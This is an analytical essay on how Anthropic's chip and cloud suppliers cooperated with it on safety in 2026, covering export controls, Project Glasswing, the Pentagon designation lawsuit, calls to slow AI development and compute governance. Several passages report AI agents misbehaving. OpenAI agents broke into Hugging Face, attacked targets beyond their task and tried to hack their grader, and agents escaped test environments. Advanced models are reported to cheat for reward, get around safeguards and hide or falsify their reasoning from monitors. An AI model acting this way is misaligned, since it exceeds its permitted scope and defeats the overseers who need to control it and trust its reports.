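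Huang told senators at a public hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, a claim that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund still uses against him. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. His first principle is still that the world's AI should run on American technology. He has accepted the government's right to set limits, but he has not adopted Anthropic's reasons for wanting them.

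The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the next defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text that month. Existing licensing rules and the Dutch limits on lithography exports remained in force.

### What the ties changed

The dated statements give little sign that supply or investment changed either company's position. Anthropic wanted strict controls before Nvidia agreed to invest and attacked chip sales in stronger language afterwards. Nvidia opposed new controls for about a year after the agreement. When it changed course, it faced a new rule, several congressional investigations and a scandal involving its chief executive. These pressures are a much more plausible cause of the change than a customer's opinion. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*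 (Hendrix, 2026) records both the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat accusing the company of endangering national security.

Nvidia's small stake in Anthropic could not offset lost sales to China either. Nvidia would have earned about $1.2 billion from its $2.4 billion of sales there, after the 25% payment to the government. Export controls would have had to raise Anthropic's value by more than $130 billion for Nvidia's stake to gain that much.

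Anthropic could risk criticising Nvidia partly because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon. Nvidia had little reason to punish a large customer over a policy that the government would decide. It went ahead with its purchase of Anthropic's shares ten months after Amodei's remarks in Davos.

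## Security work and legal support between Anthropic and its suppliers

Nvidia and Anthropic were working together on computer security while they were arguing about exports to China. In April 2026 Nvidia and four of Anthropic's other suppliers joined Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. A month earlier, Microsoft had supported Anthropic in court against the US Defense Department. In both cases, organisations that sell Anthropic nothing behaved in much the same way, so dependence may not explain the suppliers' cooperation.

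### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws and use them to break in. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before such models became common.

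Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 other organisations as launch partners. Five supply Anthropic with chips or computing: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. The other six are Apple, the network company Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 additional organisations also received access.

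Partners used the model to search their own software and agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so participants shared it equally. After that, it charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Two million dollars is trivial to Google or Nvidia, so the free use can hardly have been why they joined.

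AWS, Google and Microsoft also distributed the model through their clouds. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* explains that AWS offered it only to customers on an approved list, with detailed logs and encryption that the customer controlled. Limiting sales is one form of cooperation on safety, and AWS could take part only because it already sold Anthropic's models. But Anthropic had decided to restrict the model, so AWS gave up no sales it could have made on its own.

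### What the partners found and fixed

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic did not give separate totals for its chip and cloud suppliers. AWS reported that the model had found more ways to strengthen code that AWS already reviewed continuously, and Microsoft expected to keep releasing larger batches of security patches.

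Anthropic gave more detail about the open-source software it scanned itself. By May its model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 75 that they had fixed. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

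Fixes still lagged far behind reports in the autumn. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws of all severities, found by several Claude models. It had reported 5,087 of them and knew of 629 fixes, or about one for every eight reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals had fallen since October because many reports were duplicates.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust its figures without giving enough detail. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but its detailed list contained only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer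 had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The partners' total of 10,000 is even harder to check, because companies usually keep flaws secret until they have fixed them.

Even so, the project has made other people safer. One repaired flaw, in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anthropic found that flaw in its own scanning, so it does not show what the suppliers contributed. The suppliers mainly repaired their own products, which also protects their many customers.

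Anthropic has since widened access to the project. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries including power, water, healthcare and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). 9to5Mac relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung was among them. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that any qualifying security team could apply for, and moved the existing partners into one of them.

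### Whether dependence explains who joined

Nearly half of the launch partners were Anthropic's suppliers, but that may reflect how Anthropic chose them. It wanted organisations whose software would cause widespread harm if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Google, Microsoft and AWS would have qualified even if they had sold Anthropic nothing. TSMC and Micron make chips that Anthropic's computing relies on, but they were not launch partners, and neither writes much software that other organisations run.

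OpenAI's own programme offered a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to approved defenders. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* describes it as direct competition for Glasswing. The supporters OpenAI named included five of Glasswing's 11 launch partners: Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Palo Alto Networks. Of these, only Nvidia is a major supplier of chips or computing to Anthropic or OpenAI.

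OpenAI's list also included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and several other banks, but not Microsoft or Broadcom, which both supply OpenAI. The list was incomplete, so their absence proves little. Still, an interest in secure software explains the two sets of names better than dependence on either lab does.

The condition for a safety measure, sb > c, helps explain why. A company that repairs its own software usually gains more than it spends, so the cost, c, is negative, and the company has a reason to join even if s, its shared fate with the lab, is zero.

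An existing supply relationship probably made the work easier. AWS already had secure systems for running Claude, and Anthropic had already worked with its engineers. That could have brought AWS into the project sooner or given it a larger role, but Apple and JPMorganChase, which were not cloud or chip suppliers, joined on the same day.

### Microsoft's brief against the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was over Anthropic's opposition to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he would bar military contractors from doing business with the company.

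The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The formal order was narrower than Hegseth's threat. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the order covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

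Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the next day Microsoft asked the court to let it file a brief in support. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military (Microsoft, 2026). The department had given itself six months to replace Claude but had made the order effective immediately for contractors. Microsoft said it and other suppliers would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild some of them, and perhaps renegotiate contracts. It asked the court to suspend the order for existing contracts while the case continued.

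In this case, Microsoft depended on Anthropic as a buyer of its models, not as a supplier of computing, and it could replace Claude with another model given time and money. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of deepening ties between the companies.

Microsoft was also worried about the precedent. It warned that the department might use the same power in other contract disputes, and that companies might avoid government work as a result. An invented example shows how much this fear could matter. Suppose that removing Claude would cost a contractor $50 million. Suppose also that, if the order stood, the contractor would face a 1% chance of receiving the same label and losing $20 billion. The expected loss from the precedent is

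0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million,

which is four times the cost of removing Claude. A contractor that did not use Claude at all would still have four-fifths of the same reason to object. Either contractor would also have to consider the risk of angering a large customer.

Microsoft also expressed some agreement with Anthropic's policy. It wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. This position is weaker than Anthropic's because it does not rule out weapons that pick their own targets in an existing war. Microsoft added that its position was consistent with the law and that the government accepted it. It did not promise to refuse military work that crossed either line, so agreeing with Anthropic committed it to little.

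### What other companies did

In early March, a day after Microsoft made a similar statement, Google and Amazon said their cloud customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Defense Department. This helped Anthropic keep its other customers, but the companies were also protecting their own sales and doing no more than the order allowed. Jensen Huang was less supportive, saying shortly before the government acted that he hoped the two sides could settle the dispute but that it would not be the end of the world if they failed.

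OpenAI also opposed the designation, although it had the most to gain from Anthropic's exclusion and had just reached its own agreement with the department. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, backed Anthropic in a separate brief. OpenAI neither supplied Anthropic nor bought from it, so dependence cannot explain its position. But it sold to the same customer and could have been designated next.

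Support also came from outside the industry. BCLP, a law firm, filed a brief for a taxpayers' foundation that objected on free-speech and free-market grounds. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later urged a rehearing of the case (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The theologians argued that Anthropic's position was consistent with Catholic teaching.

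Microsoft's reliance on Claude gave it a more urgent reason to act than most of these groups had, and that reliance shaped the request for more time. The precedent better explains why the opposition was so broad. The supporters who most clearly agreed with Anthropic's limits were those with no commercial interest in the outcome.

### Two courts and two outcomes

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the department had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation and the wider government ban in March. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she cited how the department kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a security risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was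 ‘illegal and baseless’*, writes that she found the department had retaliated unlawfully. Lin might well have reached that finding without hearing about Microsoft's costs.

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

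On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other while its request is pending.

The September ruling could discourage safety limits like those that started the dispute. A cloud company that forbids some military uses of its AI must now consider whether the government will treat that restriction as a supply-chain risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, criticised the ruling for creating this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The association's members have a reason to oppose the ruling whether or not they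 agree with Anthropic about weapons.

### The June withdrawal

The government used a different power against Anthropic on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

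The restrictions ended on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved it, according to a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The notice attributes the change to that approval, so it gives no reason to credit a supplier.

The cloud companies sell access to Claude, so they had a commercial reason to want the models back. But lobbying for a quick return would not necessarily have been cooperation on safety. If the government was right about the safeguards, a quick return would have given customers the models sooner but put people outside the deal at greater risk. Helping Anthropic fix the weakness would have met the definition much more clearly.

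The order also gave other companies reason to worry about receiving similar ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A cloud company that sells several labs' models would have to prepare for such orders even without a special tie to Anthropic.

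### The Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI

Companies also work together through standing organisations, which could make cooperation last longer than a single project or court case. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research and share good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join, so a company that only makes chips or lithography machines does not qualify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run clouds, qualify because they also build models.

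In 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The agreement gives rivals a regular channel for warnings, but antitrust law limits what they can decide together, and the Forum cannot order a member to delay a model. Members also have commercial reasons to share some information. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models.

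The Coalition for Secure AI covers more layers of the supply chain. OASIS Open, a technical standards body, launched it in July 2024. Its founders included the chip companies Nvidia and Intel, the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the labs Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco, IBM and PayPal were also founders. None of the founders made lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, and Intel was the only one with a large chip-manufacturing business. TSMC, which most of the others rely on, was not a founder.

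The Coalition publishes guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against threats such as stolen models and tampered training data. Its sponsors pay fees and can help direct the work, but they do not have to adopt what it produces. The Coalition also does not cover much of what concerns the Frontier Model Forum, such as whether a lab should release a model that could help someone cause a disaster. PayPal can benefit from better security guidance without depending on Nvidia or Anthropic or accepting any limit on its own sales.

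## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs said publicly that they wanted AI development to slow down. A slowdown could cost their suppliers a lot of sales, so the suppliers' reactions are a harder test of cooperation along the chain than Project Glasswing, which cost them very little.

### What the lab leaders proposed

The first call came in July, when senior staff at several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and urged the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to the writer Amee Vanderpool.

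On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

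He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its competitors did.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

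The labs' conduct over the next two months was mixed. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. In early November a monitoring group said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). This acceleration is awkward for Amodei, although faster progress was one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

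Anthropic took a more costly step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

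In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) called for a law to make such restraint compulsory. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability until safety measures caught up. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

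Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

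### Warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six days before Anthropic announced its delay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

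The sources described two technical problems. First, labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by getting around their safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

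Many of the fears that researchers and other employees described to Axios were about management. They were afraid that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Axios relied on two dozen anonymous sources, so its reporting doesn't establish how common these views are among thousands of employees. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

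Staff were also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use. This would make it harder for criminals to use them, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model.

Whether labs delay training or release also matters to suppliers. If a lab keeps training but releases nothing, both the lab and the cloud companies that sell access to its models lose sales, but the lab still needs plenty of processors. If it stops training, it may need fewer processors, which would hurt chip designers and the factories that make their chips.

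### Where the suppliers stood

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang spoke against a slowdown two days before Amodei's first essay, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). His advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic ten months earlier.

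Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly supported the idea, according to Parekh. Microsoft rents computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was backing two of its customers. Google and SpaceXAI also supply Anthropic with computing, and Hassabis and Musk supported the idea too. But all three companies develop their own AI models, whereas Nvidia earns nearly all its money from selling hardware.

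That difference could explain the split. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slower race could save labs money, but most of that money would have gone to their suppliers. Suppose a lab spends 30 less on computing and loses 10 in sales because its next model is late. The lab is 20 better off. If its suppliers would have kept three-quarters of the 30 as gross profit, they are 22.5 worse off. The gain and loss would nearly cancel out for a company that is both a lab and a supplier, while a company that only sells chips would have no gain to offset its loss.

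Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Huang may simply believe that faster progress is better for the world. Parekh, who doesn't sell chips, agreed with him.

Manufacturers further up the chain, including ASML and TSMC, are expanding because they expect demand to keep growing. These spending plans give them a reason to dislike a long slowdown, whatever their views on safety.

Nvidia was willing to join the labs in a less demanding agreement. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document on AI safety. Huang signed it alongside Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, labs should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee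 the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Several of these practices were already in use, and none requires a slowdown.

In September, Nvidia's chief executive opposed a measure that could reduce chip sales and signed measures that would mostly cost other companies money. This fits the prediction that a supplier will support safety measures that don't reduce its sales and resist those that do. It is weak confirmation, though, because a request from the White House would have been enough reason to sign.

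### When a delay is good for the public but bad for the firms

Even if every company in the chain agreed about the pace of development, they might agree on a pace that was too fast for everyone else. Suppose a lab and its suppliers would earn 100 in total by releasing a model promptly and 80 by releasing it after a delay. The delay would prevent expected harm of 60, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The firms would bear a fraction f of that harm themselves. They gain from the delay only if

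60f > 20,

so f must be greater than one third.

| Fraction of harm the firms bear (f) | Harm the firms avoid by delaying | Firms' gain after losing 20 in earnings | Outsiders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6 | −14 | 54 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In every row, the firms and outsiders together gain 40 from waiting, not counting what customers lose. When f is one tenth, the firms release the model promptly because they would lose 14 by waiting, even though it would save outsiders 54.

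Closer ties between the firms don't change f. If the lab signed longer contracts with its suppliers, sold them shares or merged with them, the firms as a group would still compare a loss of 20 with a saving of 60f. Better coordination would only help them choose whatever was best for the group.

In some cases closer ties could make a delay less likely. Suppose that f is one fifth and the lab would bear all of the firms' share of the harm, which is 12. Of the 20 in lost earnings, 8 would fall on the lab and 12 on its suppliers. A lab that considered only itself would delay, because it would avoid 12 of harm at a cost of 8. If it also counted a fraction s of its suppliers' losses, it would delay only if

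12 > 8 + 12s,

which requires s to be less than one third. A lab with a stronger interest than that in its suppliers' success would release the model promptly. Ties would have the opposite effect if an accident would mainly hurt the suppliers, because the lab would then have more reason to prevent it.

The behaviour of rival labs can matter more than any of this. If other labs go ahead while this one waits, they take some of its customers, and the lab and its suppliers earn 60 instead of 80. The delay also prevents only 30 of harm, because the rivals release similar models anyway. The firms would lose 40 to prevent 30, so waiting would leave them worse off even if they bore all of the harm. If all the labs waited, the firms might lose only 10 and the delay would again prevent 60 of harm, so the firms would gain whenever f was above one sixth. This is the competitive pressure that lab staff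 described in July, and it explains why Amodei wanted rivals to coordinate.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

Several things outside the supply chain can raise f. The most direct is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 60 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 6,000. If the lab and its suppliers have 1,000 between them, their expected payment is at most 1% of 1,000, or 10, even if the courts hold them responsible for all the harm. That is one sixth of the expected harm and half of what it would take to make them wait.

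A law could require the firms to carry insurance for another 2,000. A fair premium would be 20 if the lab released the model promptly and close to zero if it waited. Counting the 10 that the firms could expect to pay out of their own funds, a delay would now save them 30, more than the 20 it would cost. But if the insurer could not judge the risk and charged 20 either way, a delay would save the firms only 10, and they would not wait. Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer, or an evaluator it trusts, can find out how careful the lab has been.

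Reputation can raise f without a court. A lab whose model causes an accident may lose customers and staff even when the victims receive no compensation. Amodei describes a milder version of this pressure. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, and recruiters can respond only to practices they can see.

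Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such pressure is enough. Amodei compared evaluators inside labs to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the example, if there is no penalty for a danger that an evaluator reports, the report leaves f almost unchanged, apart from the effect of any damage to the lab's reputation. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

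### Who pays while a model waits

A lab's contracts with its suppliers determine how they divide the cost of a delay. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner, who takes both figures from Anthropic's final prospectus. If payments are spread evenly, that is about $1.4 billion a week, or $8.2 billion in six weeks.

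Delaying its training for six weeks will cost Anthropic less than $8.2 billion, because it can use much of the computing for other work. But its purchase commitments are fixed, so it can't save the money by leaving the machines idle.

Suppose a lab rents computers for 10 a month, and the cloud company spends 3 a month on electricity and other running costs. If the lab stops using them for two months and pays only for what it uses, it saves 20. The cloud company loses that 20 in rent but saves 6 in running costs, so it is 14 worse off. If the lab has promised to pay regardless, it saves nothing and the cloud company is 6 better off. The two companies together save 6 in either case, so the contract affects only how the gains and losses are split between them.

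With fixed commitments, a short delay therefore costs suppliers much less than it costs the lab, which decides whether to delay. A lab could negotiate the right to postpone its payments during a safety delay, but the cloud company would presumably charge for that right and would then have a reason to object whenever the lab used it.

A longer slowdown would gradually shift the losses to suppliers. The lab would keep paying the cloud company until its commitments ran out, and then order less. The cloud company would then buy fewer processors from Nvidia, and Nvidia would order fewer chips from TSMC. ASML would be among the last to lose sales, perhaps years after the lab first slowed down. Nvidia can therefore have good reason to oppose a long slowdown even if it would lose nothing from a six-week delay.

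Anthropic could afford a short delay. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover 20 months of payments at the current rate. But that rate will probably rise, since about $830 billion of the commitments falls due after the first year. Anthropic orders capacity long before it expects to use it, so a decision to slow down in 2028 could come too late to avoid payments it agreed to in 2026.

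### The antitrust lawsuit

If delaying alone is too expensive, the labs could delay together, but US antitrust law may forbid this. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and thought it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin work. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

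On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed Buist v. Anthropic in a federal court in California, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the suit accuses the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want a court order to stop the alleged agreement and three times their losses in damages.

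The complaint relies on the executives' own statements and press reports, not on leaked emails or secret meetings, and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

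The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour, because companies may independently make the same choice. The labs could argue that their leaders only shared an opinion about what the industry should do. Lehane's remark makes that argument harder for OpenAI, although working together on safety tests is not the same as agreeing to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay should be easier to defend if the company made the decision alone.

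If a court did find that labs had agreed to slow down, their good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a joint slowdown is very close to the society's, so a waiver or a law would make a big difference. Labs can safely lobby for one together, because the court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to campaign jointly for legislation.

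Courts are usually more lenient towards agreements between a supplier and its customer than towards agreements between rivals. Rival labs sell competing products, so an agreement between them to slow down takes away customers' alternative. A chip designer and a lab sell products that work together, so each normally wants the other to sell more at a lower price. A lab that accepts a restriction from its supplier also still has to compete with other labs. In Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania (1977), which concerned a television maker's limits on where its retailers could sell its sets, the Supreme Court held that judges should weigh the overall effect of such limits because they can help one brand compete against others. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal without weighing their effects.

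This leniency has limits. Courts look harder at a restriction if the supplier has a lot of market power, as Nvidia and TSMC do. A supplier also can't arrange an agreement among competing customers. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to stop selling certain toys to discount clubs, and each agreed on condition that the others did the same. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect made an illegal agreement with each other. A court could reach the same conclusion if a foundry or cloud company enforced a limit that each lab had accepted only because its rivals would too.

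Google would find it especially hard to use the more lenient rule. It supplies Anthropic with chips and owns part of the company, but its Gemini models also compete with Claude. A court could treat an agreement between the two companies to release models more slowly as an agreement between rivals, even if it were part of a chip contract.

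## Proposals to make chips and computing conditional on safety

Since 2023, researchers have proposed using labs' dependence on their suppliers to enforce safety rules. Chip and cloud companies would serve only labs that met certain conditions, such as holding a licence or passing an outside audit. The suppliers would not have to care about safety themselves if the law gave them enough reason to refuse labs that did not meet the conditions.

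### Computing power as a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is by far the easiest of these for governments to control. Its reasons include some that Amodei gave for export controls: methods spread easily, while officials can count advanced chips and few companies can make them. A chip is also a physical object that a seller can withhold, and large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Five of the paper's 19 authors had positions at OpenAI, so the idea came partly from inside the labs. The 19 authors disagreed about which of the policies in the paper, if any, governments should adopt.

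*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for how much computing a customer has used:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 60 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as its main threshold for reporting a training run. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting this much computing would cost at least $100 million, so a rule with that threshold would affect only a few large companies.

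### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Cloud companies are the suppliers closest to the labs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check what labs report to the government and cut off labs that break the rules.

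To do any of this, cloud providers have to know who their customers are. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers record who owns and runs any company that orders a very large amount of computing, and how the company plans to use it. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the scheme, providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that the law require providers to deny large-scale computing to anyone whose identity they had not verified.

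Cloud companies already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines running. They know which chips a customer has rented and for how long, and they can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data with each other but little with the internet, so cloud companies can often distinguish it from other work. But they normally can't see a customer's code or data, so they can't tell what a model was trained on or whether the lab tested it for dangerous abilities.

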